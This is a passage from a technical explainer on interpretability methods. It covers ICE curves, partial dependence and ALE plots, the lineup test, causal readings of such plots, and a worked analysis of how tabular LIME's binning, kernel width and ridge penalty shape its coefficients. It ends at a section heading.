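Drawing one curve for each group of similar cases is a compromise between one curve per case and one curve for everybody. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, including REPID and GADGET. They use a decision tree to split the data on the other features until the centred curves within each group are nearly the same. GADGET measures how much the curves in a group still differ by using the typical distance between a case's centred curve and the group's average.

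For $x_2$ in the running example, the typical distance is 2.89, the same as the standard deviation of each curve, because the average curve is flat. Splitting the cases at $x_3=0$ reduces this distance to zero in both groups. The explanation for A is then "when $x_3$ is at or above 0, the prediction rises by 5 per unit of $x_2$", which is true of every case in A's group.

Such splits can also deal with extrapolation, but only if they happen to use a feature that is tied to the one being varied. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ share a sign, the group with $x_3$ at or above 0 contains no negative values of $x_2$, so a curve drawn over that group's range stops at 0. If $x_2$ were instead tied to a feature that the tree never used, the curve would still run through impossible cases. For strongly correlated features, *Interpretability-by-Design* recommends a variant based on ALE.

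### When the unlikely inputs matter

Still, the person may want an explanation that is true to the model, including what it does at unlikely inputs. In Chen and colleagues' terms, an ICE curve is "interventional" because it changes one feature even if the resulting combination is odd. "Observational" explanations account for which values tend to occur together.

Suppose a bank has to choose between $f$ and $g$, and that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have had the same sign in every application so far. The two models are equally accurate on past data and have identical ALE plots for $x_2$. An application may eventually arrive with $x_2=-0.75$ and $x_3=0.6$, perhaps because of a typing error, a new kind of customer or someone trying to game the system. The models' predictions will then differ by 7.5, which the full ICE curves would have shown in advance.

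Hooker and Mentch's objection is therefore strong against treating the unsupported part of a curve as evidence about applicants, but much weaker against using that part to find out how the model behaves. Drawing the whole curve with the unsupported part marked shows both how the model behaves and which part is poor evidence about applicants. The usual practice of drawing the whole curve in one style seems harder to justify.

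### Would another model give the same curve?

Even good predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable curve. Apley repeated his simulation 50 times with added noise, each time fitting a small neural network to 200 new cases. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, explaining between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation. Yet Apley found many of the PDPs too inaccurate to be of much use, while the ALE plots were close to the truth every time. Since a PDP is an average of ICE curves, many of the ICE curves must have been wrong as well.

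The obvious check is to train a few different models on the same data and draw the instance's curve for each. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, made this comparison using PDPs for house prices in 506 areas of Boston, with a random forest, boosted trees and BART, another tree-based model. In all three, the predicted price hardly changed with air pollution until a level of about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where it dropped. BART's plot also had an odd shape between 0.6 and 0.7. The drop is more credible than the odd shape because it appeared in all three models. Agreement is weaker evidence in ranges with no data, because similar algorithms may fill a gap in similar ways.

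The models also need to be reasonably accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that a feature's importance in an inaccurate model doesn't necessarily reflect its importance in the process that generated the data. The wine network, for instance, explained only about 37% of the variance in the scores it was trained on.

Interactions are especially doubtful, because a flexible model can fit them to noise. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether the 348 strongest interactions in a set of fitted clinical models held in separate test data. Only 35 (10%) did, compared with 6% of randomly chosen feature pairs. Of the 79 that passed a check on the training data, 23% held in the test data. Interactions are hard to detect, so some of those that failed may still be real. Even so, crossing ICE curves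 from a single fitted model are weak evidence that a feature's effect really differs between cases.

### The lineup test

Goldstein and colleagues' lineup test checks whether the differences between curves are larger than the algorithm would produce by chance. The idea comes from police lineups. The procedure for a feature $x_S$ is as follows.

1. Fit an additive model, $g^*(x_S)+h^*(x_C)$, to the real outcomes and keep the residuals, meaning the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values.
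2. Create artificial outcomes by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values, or by adding each case's own residual with a random sign. In these data $x_S$ has no interactions.
3. Train the original algorithm on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are 19 such plots, and place the real plot among them at random.
5. Ask someone to pick the plot that looks different.

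If $x_S$ has no interactions in the real process either, the real plot is one of 20 similar plots and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct pick is significant at the 0.05 level. The artificial plots may well contain crossing curves, which show the viewer how much crossing comes from fitting noise.

The depression plot passed this test easily, and Goldstein and colleagues thought it would have stood out among more than 20 plots. The wine data gave a much weaker result. The pH curves had looked impressive on their own, with the score changing by roughly 40% of its range between the lowest and highest pH. In the lineup, the real plot looked more extreme than most of the others, but so did a plot with no interactions behind it, and a viewer could easily have chosen that one instead. Goldstein and colleagues call this only modest evidence.

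The viewer must not have seen the real plot beforehand, and the result depends on how well the additive model in the first step fits. The test also requires the training data and 19 rounds of retraining, so someone who can only query the finished model cannot run it. A positive result makes it more likely that the feature's effect varies between cases, but it applies to the plot as a whole, and a particular instance's curve could still be wrong.

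### When a curve shows the effect of a change

Zhao and Hastie set out when such plots can have a causal meaning. They begin with a coincidence. The formula for the PDP is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened:

$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\int E[Y\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_C=x_C]\;dP(x_C).$$

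The term $do(X_S=x_S)$ means that someone sets the feature to $x_S$ rather than just observing that value. If $f$ estimates the average outcome well, a PDP computes the right-hand side. The formula holds if none of the other features in $X_C$ is a direct or indirect effect of $X_S$, and if $X_C$ blocks every back-door path between $X_S$ and the outcome, which roughly means that it accounts for all their common causes.

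An ICE curve leaves out the averaging. Under the same conditions, it estimates what the average outcome would be if someone set $x_S$ to $z$ for cases that share the instance's other feature values. This also requires data at those combinations, so there is no basis for a causal reading of the parts of the curve that lack such data. Zhao and Hastie stress that judging whether the conditions hold takes subject knowledge, which they want the analyst to write down as a diagram of causes and effects.

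The simplest mistake is to plot an effect as if it were a cause. In one of Zhao and Hastie's examples, a teacher uses students' grades to predict how many hours they studied. The predictions may be good, and the curve rises with the grade, but giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long that student studied.

In the running example, suppose $f$ is the true law behind the outcome, and changing the sign of $x_2$ also changes the sign of $x_3$. A's curve gives −3.61 at $x_2=-0.75$. But if someone actually lowered A's $x_2$ to −0.75, $x_3$ would become negative too, and the outcome would stay at $0.14+3.75=3.89$. The curve is off by 7.5 even though the model is perfect.

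A feature can also affect something outside the model, such as the treatment a patient receives. Zhao and Hastie describe a well-known 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which an algorithm associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. Hospital policy was to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Switching "asthma" from no to yes would lower the predicted risk, which fairly describes outcomes under that policy, but a doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of this prediction could do great harm.

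Adding features to the model doesn't necessarily help. An ICE curve holds every other feature fixed, including any that would change in response to the one being varied. Fixing a feature that is a common effect of two unrelated causes can also create a misleading association between those causes. In the Boston data, Zhao and Hastie assume that air pollution doesn't affect any of the other features, which is plausible for features like the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. To interpret the curve causally, they would also have to assume that the data include all the common causes of pollution and prices. They leave open whether the drop at 0.67 is causal.

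The treatment curves from the depression trial come closer to meeting the conditions than most. The other features are demographic facts and medical history, which the treatment can't have changed, and if treatment was assigned at random, it shares no common causes with the outcome. Goldstein and colleagues therefore interpret a switch of treatment as showing how the same patient might have responded to the alternative. Marital status, which seems to modify the treatment's effect, wasn't assigned at random, so it may share causes with the outcome.

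### Changing two features at once

A single-feature curve can pass all these checks and still miss what happens when two features change together. In the original example, where the features are independent, lowering instance A's $x_2$ from 0.75 to −0.75 reduces the prediction from 3.89 to −3.61, and so does lowering its $x_3$ from 0.6 to −0.6. Making both changes leaves the prediction unchanged at $0.14+3.75=3.89$. Subtracting both drops from 3.89 would give −11.11, far below anything the model can return.

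An ICE curve can also make an important feature look irrelevant. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or large savings. An applicant with both gets flat curves for income and savings, because either one is enough for approval, even though the decision depends entirely on these two features.

A two-feature surface solves this by running the model over a grid of values for both features, with the others fixed. A's surface for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is $0.14+5x_2$ where $x_3$ is at or above 0 and $0.14-5x_2$ where $x_3$ is negative, so it is easy to see that the slope reverses. Plotting the real cases on the surface also shows where there are no data. For example, if $x_2$ and $x_3$ always shared a sign, two of the four quadrants would be empty.

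Surfaces take many queries to compute and time to read. With 100 values per feature, one surface takes 10,000 queries, and ten features make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to reserve surfaces for pairs that are likely to change together or that already show signs of an interaction. Apley recommends two-feature plots for averages too when interactions are strong. For the model $x_1x_2$, with both features standard normal and a correlation of $\rho$, the PDP for $x_1$ is flat, but the ALE plot is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2-1)$. He considers the choice between them largely academic, because neither curve means much without the interaction.

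A surface still can't show an interaction among three features. In a model of bicycle rentals, *Interpretability-by-Design* found that the effect of the hour depended on both the year and whether it was a working day. It drew separate curves for different conditions, and in its small study of 25 people, participants answered questions more accurately from such curves than from heat maps of feature pairs. The plotted models were designed to be readable, so the result may not carry over to black boxes. But the same approach is easy to try with ICE, as the crossing $x_2$ curves of instances A and B illustrate.

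## Fitting a LIME explanation to tabular data

An ICE curve changes one feature at a time, whereas LIME changes many at once before it fits its surrogate.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance $x$ as

$$\hat g_x=\operatorname{argmin}_{g\in G}\big[\,\Omega(g)+\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $G$ is a family of models simple enough to read, such as linear models or decision trees. Each $g$ in $G$ is a candidate surrogate, and "argmin" selects the one that minimizes the sum on the right. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, where the proximity function $\pi_x$ defines "near". The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of $g$, such as the depth of a tree.

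The surrogate and the black box take different inputs. A perturbed sample, meaning an artificial input that LIME generates, exists both as $z$, a list of ordinary feature values for $f$, and as $z'$, a list of zeros and ones for $g$. The zeros and ones are the interpretable representation, and each one answers a yes/no question, such as whether a word is present. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use the loss

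$$\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{(z,z')\in\mathcal Z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is the set of perturbed samples, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which decides how fast a sample's weight falls with distance. A squared error on a sample with weight 0.5 counts half as much as the same error right at the instance.

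LIME's penalty for linear models is zero if at most $K$ coefficients are nonzero, and infinite otherwise. The user therefore sets a hard limit, $K$, on the length of the explanation.

### The 2016 algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues' algorithm for finding such a surrogate has five steps.

1. Perturb the instance by switching off a random selection of its components, such as words or image patches, and turn the result back into an input for the black box.
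2. Run the black box on it and keep the output.
3. Weight the sample by its proximity to the instance.
4. After $N$ samples, select $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Refit the selected features by weighted least squares.

LIME uses the lasso to approximate the best set of $K$ features, because finding it exactly could mean trying every subset, and there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 features out of 30. LIME then refits the model on the selected features because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

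The running time depends on $N$ and on the speed of the black box, but not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

### What the software does with a table

Step 1 doesn't carry over to a table of numbers, because a value such as a patient's age can't be deleted the way a word can be deleted from a text. Ribeiro's Python package, also called lime, therefore has a separate procedure for tables, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses mathematically. For numerical features, the procedure works as follows.

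1. Cut each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of a dataset, usually the training data. Record the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
2. For each perturbed sample, pick one bin per feature at random, independently of the other features.
3. Draw a value inside each chosen bin from a truncated Gaussian, which is a normal distribution with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
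4. For each feature, record 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the instance and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Run the black box on the sample and weight the sample by the number of zeros.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the zeros and ones.

LIME uses the instance only after steps 2 and 3, when it computes the zeros and ones and the weights. The samples therefore spread over the whole range of the data. For a categorical feature, the software draws a category with probability equal to its frequency in the training data and records whether it matches the instance's category.

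The weight of sample $i$ is

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{m_i}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $m_i$ is the number of features in a different bin from the instance and $\nu$ is the kernel width. The count $m_i$ is also the squared distance between the sample's list of zeros and ones and the instance's, which is all ones. The extra 2 means that a given width produces a slightly wider neighbourhood here than in the 2016 formula.

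Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. The LIME documentation gives $0.75\sqrt d$ instead, as does the source code, which is copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, also report $0.75\sqrt d$ and interpret it as 75% of the largest possible distance between two lists of zeros and ones. With three features, the software's width is 1.30 and the published formula's is 1.5, a small difference that changes the coefficients below. With the software's width, a sample that shares no bin with the instance keeps a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features.

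The software draws 5,000 samples by default, and the first is always the instance itself. It reports at most ten features. It selects them with the lasso, as in the 2016 algorithm, only if the user requests it. Otherwise, if the user asks for six features or fewer, the software adds them to the model one at a time. If the user asks for more, it fits a model with all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

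The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The default penalty weight is 1, which has a negligible effect when there are thousands of samples. In the running example, it shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2%.

These defaults are unlikely to have changed recently. DepScope's *lime* page lists the latest version as 0.2.0.1, last updated in June 2020. Much older versions may give different explanations, since an earlier update added the truncated Gaussian, according to GitHub's *Releases* page.

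### Five samples worked by hand

In the running example, each feature is uniform between −1 and 1, so the quartiles fall at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Instance A, at $(0.7,\,0.75,\,0.6)$, is in the top bin for all three features. The yes/no features are therefore "$x_1>0.5$", "$x_2>0.5$" and "$x_3>0.5$".

In the perturbed sample $(0.2,\,-0.25,\,0.6)$, only the third value is above 0.5, so the yes/no features are $(0,0,1)$. Since $x_3$ is positive, the black box returns $0.04-1.25=-1.21$. Two features are in a different bin from A's, so the weight is $\exp(-2/3.375)=0.55$ with the software's width. The width in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper gives $\exp(-2/4.5)=0.64$. The table adds A and three more samples.

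| Sample | Yes/no features | Output of $f$ | Weight, width $0.75\sqrt d$ | Weight, width $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.75, 0.6), A itself | 1, 1, 1 | 3.89 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.95, 0.9) | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.6, −0.8) | 1, 1, 0 | −2.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| (0.2, −0.25, 0.6) | 0, 0, 1 | −1.21 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| (−0.3, −0.7, −0.2) | 0, 0, 0 | 3.44 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The first two rows have the same yes/no features but different outputs, so no surrogate can reproduce both. The weights also don't depend on distance within a bin. The second row gets full weight even though its $x_3$ is 0.3 away from A's. A copy of A with $x_3$ lowered by 0.11, to 0.49, would get a weight of only 0.74.

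### The coefficients

With enough samples, the random noise averages out and the coefficients settle at fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values. Because the procedure draws the features independently, it can be rearranged into a difference between two weighted averages:

$$\beta_j=\frac{E[\pi f\mid z_j=1]}{E[\pi\mid z_j=1]}-\frac{E[\pi f\mid z_j=0]}{E[\pi\mid z_j=0]}.$$

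The first term is the weighted average output of the samples in the instance's bin for feature $j$, and the second is the weighted average output of the other samples.

The coefficient for $x_1$ is easy to work out, because $0.2\,x_1$ is a separate term in the model. The average value of $x_1$ is 0.75 in A's bin and −0.25 across the other three. The difference is 1, so the coefficient is 0.20 whatever the kernel width.

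For $x_2$ and $x_3$, the averages depend on both features. Leaving out the small $x_1$ term, the average outputs are as follows.

| | $x_3$ in A's bin | $x_3$ in another bin |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ in A's bin | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| $x_2$ in another bin | −1.25 | 0.42 |

Having $x_2$ in A's bin raises the average output by 5 when $x_3$ is also in A's bin, and lowers it by 1.67 when $x_3$ is elsewhere. The samples with $x_3$ in A's bin carry 31% of the total weight, because that bin has a weight of 1 and the other three have 0.74 each. The coefficient of $x_2$ is therefore $0.31\times5-0.69\times1.67=0.40$. The table is symmetric, so the coefficient of $x_3$ is also 0.40.

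| Interpretable feature | Coefficient, width $0.75\sqrt d$ | Coefficient, width $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1>0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $x_2>0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| $x_3>0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.29 |

LIME ranks the features correctly, but it makes $x_2$ and $x_3$ look only twice as influential as $x_1$, which hardly affects the predictions. The coefficients for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are small because the default neighbourhood is wide enough to mix cases with opposite slopes.

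Results from single runs with 5,000 samples would scatter around these values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg's proof guarantees results close to the formula only for more than $10^{14}$ samples in this example, which is more than anyone uses. But the bound is very conservative, and in their experiments the averages over 100 runs of 5,000 samples matched the formula.

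### Reading a coefficient

LIME's output for A would include a line such as "$x_2>0.50$: 0.40". This means that, in LIME's weighted samples, predictions are on average 0.40 higher when $x_2$ is above 0.5 than when it is at or below 0.5.

The coefficient for $x_2$ compares A's bin with the other bins, so it isn't the slope, which A's ICE curve shows to be 5 per unit of $x_2$. The coefficient for $x_1$ equals the true slope of 0.2 only by coincidence. If A's $x_1$ were in the bin from 0 to 0.5, the coefficient would be 0.07, and in the two bins below that it would be −0.07 and −0.20. The slope is the same in every bin, but the coefficient changes because each bin is compared with a different set of alternatives. A coefficient can therefore be negative even when increasing the feature always raises the prediction.

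A coefficient is also not a share of the prediction. The three coefficients add up to 0.99 and the intercept is −0.27, so the surrogate predicts 0.72 for A, while the black box predicts 3.89. Shapley values, by contrast, add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that default LIME cannot match the black box at every instance, because all instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Raising A's $x_2$ from 0.51 to 0.99 increases the black box's prediction from 2.69 to 5.09, but the coefficients stay the same.

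Many users will read the coefficient as the effect of changing the feature for this one case, and LIME's own materials encourage this. A blog post in the code repository describes a text classifier that gives one document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. Two of the document's words have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and the post subtracts both from 0.57 to predict a probability of 0.31 once the words are removed. According to the post, the classifier's actual output is close to that.

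The same subtraction fails badly for A. Removing "$x_3>0.5$" should lower the prediction by 0.40, from 3.89 to 3.49. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ keep their values and $x_3$ moves at random to one of the other three bins, the prediction is 3.89 a third of the time and −3.61 otherwise, for an average of −1.11, a drop of 5. The subtraction works when the features' effects are additive, which may have been roughly true for those two words.

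### With binning switched off

Users can turn off the binning so that LIME treats the features as continuous. According to the code that Hugging Face hosts, the software then draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Users can also centre the draws on the instance being explained. The software measures distances in standard deviations and fits the surrogate to the standardised values, so each coefficient is a slope, the change in the prediction per standard deviation of the feature.

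In the running example, each feature has a standard deviation of 0.58. With the default width and draws centred on the training mean, we can work out the large-sample coefficients the same way as before.

| Feature | Binning on: in A's bin or elsewhere | Binning off: per standard deviation | Binning off: per unit | Slope of $f$ at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $x_2$ | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.87 | 5 |
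| $x_3$ | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.16 | 0 |

These coefficients are closer to what most people would expect from a "local linear approximation", and they separate $x_2$ and $x_3$ more clearly from $x_1$. But the slope for $x_2$ is still less than half the true one, and the slope for $x_3$ describes a gradual rise that doesn't exist, because a straight line can't represent the jump at 0. Because a normal distribution has tails, about 23% of the samples also include at least one value outside the black box's training range of −1 to 1.

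Neither binning features nor leaving them unbinned is obviously right. In the repository's list of planned work, the package's maintainer calls binning "definitely more interpretable" but wants to find better alternatives. The maintainer also notes that features on different scales make regression explanations hard to interpret. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the R package iml doesn't bin at all, and another R package, localModel, chooses the bins separately for each instance. An explanation labelled "LIME" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which package and settings produced it.

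### What LIME assumes

A linear surrogate can be faithful only if the black box is close to linear in the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples. With binning on, the relationship between the output and the yes/no features needs to be linear. A curved effect of a single feature does little harm, since the coefficient compares averages, but interactions between features can do a lot of harm.

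Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if the black box is a sum of single-feature functions, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's function, and that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero. For the additive model $0.2\,x_1+5\,x_2$, default LIME would return 0.20, 5.00 and 0, up to sampling noise. This model equals $f$ wherever $x_3 \ge 0$, so the coefficients for the two models differ only because the neighbourhood extends below $x_3=0$.

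LIME also assumes that the neighbourhood is realistic. The software draws every feature independently, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, the samples do not reflect correlations in the data. Suppose again that $x_2$ and $x_3$ always have the same sign in the real data. Half of LIME's samples would then give them opposite signs, which never occurs in the real data. For the model $0.2\,x_1+5\,|x_2|$, which then agrees with $f$ on every real case, LIME would give coefficients of 0.20, 1.67 and 0, compared with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 for $f$. The difference comes entirely from the impossible cases. The truncated Gaussian used within each bin can also fit the data poorly, for example in finance, where extreme values are common.

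The interpretable features must also be able to represent the black box's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain that, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. Tabular data has a similar problem, because the bin edges are quartiles of the data and may be far from the values where the model's behaviour changes. In the example, the behaviour changes at $x_3=0$, but A's bin starts at 0.5. Lowering A's $x_3$ from 0.6 to 0.3 switches the yes/no feature from 1 to 0, even though the prediction stays at 3.89.

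## Choosing LIME's settings

LIME users have to choose the bins, the kernel width and the distribution of the perturbed samples, or accept the defaults. For tabular data, a mathematical result lets users work out in advance how these choices affect the coefficients.

### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of perturbed samples grows, a feature's coefficient approaches the weighted average output in the instance's bin minus the weighted average in the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this assuming that outputs are bounded, the instance lies within the range of the bins, and the fit has no ridge penalty.

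When the kernel width is large, every weight is close to 1. With $p$ bins per feature, and $E$ standing for an average over LIME's random samples, the coefficient for feature $j$ is then

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(E[f\mid x_j\text{ in the instance's bin}]-E[f]\Big).$$

In the running example the features are independent, so the first average is the average height of the PDP over the instance's bin. The PDPs for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are flat at 0, so both coefficients are $\tfrac43(0-0)=0$. For $x_1$, the PDP averages 0.15 over A's bin, so the coefficient is $\tfrac43\times0.15=0.20$. With a very wide kernel, LIME therefore wrongly indicates that only $x_1$ matters, as the PDPs do.

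The default width is finite but grows with the number of features. Each time one more feature leaves the instance's bin, a sample's weight is multiplied by $w=e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the software's default, $w$ is 0.74 with three features, 0.91 with ten and 0.96 with twenty. If we add features that the model never uses, the coefficient for $x_2$ drops from 0.40 with three features to 0.11 with ten and 0.06 with twenty, while the coefficient for $x_1$ stays at 0.20. With ten features, default LIME would usually rank $x_1$ first.

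Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because the coefficients can behave erratically at small widths. This advice is reasonable for someone who wants repeatable coefficients. But when features interact, the coefficients at large widths come close to describing an average over the whole dataset rather than the case the user asked about.

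### The kernel width

The formula for $x_2$ is short enough to derive by hand. The average value of $x_2$ is 1 higher in A's bin than in the other bins, so the coefficient equals the average slope in $x_2$ over the weighted samples. Samples with $x_3$ in A's bin have weight 1 and a slope of +5. The other three bins for $x_3$ have weight $w$ each and slopes of −5, −5 and +5. Hence

$$\beta_2=\frac{5+w(-5-5+5)}{1+3w}=\frac{5(1-w)}{1+3w}.$$

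With $x_3$ held at its actual value, the answer would be 5. A smaller width gives an answer closer to 5 but leaves fewer samples with non-negligible weight. A common measure of how many remain is the effective number of samples, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, where $\pi_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. This is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would be about as precise. The table uses 5,000 samples. Its third column leaves out the ridge penalty, and the fourth includes it at the software's default strength.

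| Kernel width | $w$ | Coefficient of $x_2$, no penalty | Coefficient of $x_2$, default penalty | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (default in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 4,850 |
| 1.30 (default in the software) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4,730 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 4,220 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.07 | 3.01 | 514 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 4.22 | 3.89 | 161 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 4.99 | 0.36 | 79 |

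More features make the shortage of samples much worse, because a random sample rarely matches the instance on many features at once. With ten features and a width of 0.5, the effective number of samples is about 2.5 out of 5,000. In practice the weight is even more concentrated, because the software always includes the instance itself with a weight of 1, and the other 4,999 samples have a combined weight of about 0.14.

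The last row of the table shows what the penalty does at a very small width. Nearly all the 79 effective samples lie in A's bins for all three features, so they have identical yes/no features and contain no information about which feature matters. The information about $x_2$ comes mainly from samples in which $x_2$ alone is outside A's bin. There are about 234 of these, but each has a weight of only 0.00034, which adds up to 0.08. Fitting the coefficient then amounts to minimising

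$$0.079\,(4.99-\beta)^2+\beta^2.$$

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 4.99 would remove about 2 units of error but add 25 units of penalty. The sum of the two is smallest at $\beta = 0.36$. Bringing the coefficient up to 90% of its unpenalised value would take about 570,000 samples. Users can avoid needing so many by passing the software their own regression model with a weaker penalty, though the estimate would then rest on samples with very little total weight.

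Garreau and von Luxburg write that all coefficients tend to zero as the width does, and theirs did when they ran the software. The penalty seems to explain this better than their formula, which omits the penalty. The formula gives a coefficient of 5 for $x_2$ in the limit, and they show that the width makes no difference for linear models.

Without the penalty, a very narrow kernel makes LIME nearly equivalent to a coarse ICE curve. Only samples with at most one feature outside the instance's bins still affect the fit, so each coefficient compares the instance's bin for that feature with the other bins while the other features stay in the instance's bins. Widening the kernel moves LIME's explanation toward a coarse PDP.

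### When the width changes the sign

In the running example, a wide kernel makes the coefficient for $x_2$ too small. In a slightly different model, where the slope in $x_2$ switches from −5 to +5 at $x_3=0.5$ instead of 0, it makes the coefficient negative. A's prediction is still 3.89, and its ICE curve for $x_2$ still rises by 5 per unit. But A's bin is now the only one with a positive slope, and the coefficient becomes $(5-15w)/(1+3w)$. At the default width this is −1.90, so in LIME's explanation, having $x_2$ above 0.5 lowers the prediction. The coefficient is 2.11 at a width of 0.5 and changes sign at about 0.67.

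Garreau and von Luxburg found such a sign change in a kernel regression trained on chemical measurements of wine. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured how often this happens in a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest at two kernel widths, one half the other. The sign changed for 20% of the coefficients. Some of these were probably close to zero and would have changed sign between two runs at the same width, but Amoukou and Brunel don't report that comparison. Even so, 20% is a lot for a setting that most users leave at its default.

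A wide kernel can also credit features that have no influence near the instance. Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME on a model that returns $2x_2$ when a sixth feature is at or below 0, and $5x_4$ when it is above 0. The features whose scores they plot have zero weight in both cases, so by Garreau and von Luxburg's result those scores should be sampling noise. However, LIME can wrongly credit $x_4$ when the sixth feature is negative. If all six features are uniform between −1 and 1, and the instance has $x_2$ and $x_4$ both in their top bins, the large-sample coefficients at the default width are 1.04 for $x_2$ and 2.40 for $x_4$. LIME ranks $x_4$ first, although changing it would not affect this prediction.

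Some versions of LIME can give a misleading explanation of even a linear model. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a variant that weights each sample by its actual distance from the instance instead of counting bins. Their black box was $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further features that it ignored. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second one vanished. They concluded that there was no well-founded rule for choosing the width. Newer methods choose it automatically. OptiLIME, for example, looks for a balance between stability and fidelity, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

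### The bins

Instances in the same bins get the same explanation, but similar instances on opposite sides of a bin edge can get very different ones. Lowering A's $x_2$ from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction by only 0.1, but it moves A into the next bin, and the default coefficients for $x_2$ and $x_3$ both fall from 0.40 to 0.13. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may explain why other researchers found very different LIME explanations for nearby cases. Users who care about the instance's exact value can make the bins narrower or turn binning off.

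The number of bins can also remove a feature from the explanation. For a linear model, the coefficient is the model's slope $\lambda_j$ times the distance between the average sampled value in the instance's bin, $\tilde\mu_{j,b^*}$, and the average over the other bins:

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\Big(\tilde\mu_{j,b^*}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\ne b^*}\tilde\mu_{j,b}\Big).$$

Suppose an instance has $x_1=0.1$ in the running example. With four bins, its bin runs from 0 to 0.5, and $x_1$ averages 0.25 there and −0.08 over the other three. The coefficient is therefore $0.2\times0.33=0.07$. With five bins, the instance falls in the middle one, from −0.2 to 0.2. The average of $x_1$ is 0 both in that bin and over the other four, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features, each uniform between −10 and 10. When they went from four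 bins to five, all ten coefficients for a central instance became nearly zero.

The LIME documentation lists quartiles and deciles among the built-in options, and neither produces a middle bin. The lack of a middle bin protects against cancellation only when the data are symmetric. If a feature has an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, small values are frequent, large ones are rare, and the average within the third quartile equals the overall average. An instance in that quartile gets a coefficient of about $-0.08\lambda_j$, compared with $2.1\lambda_j$ in the top quartile. A user who saw only the explanation for the third-quartile instance might conclude that the model did not use the feature.

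### Independent draws and correlated features

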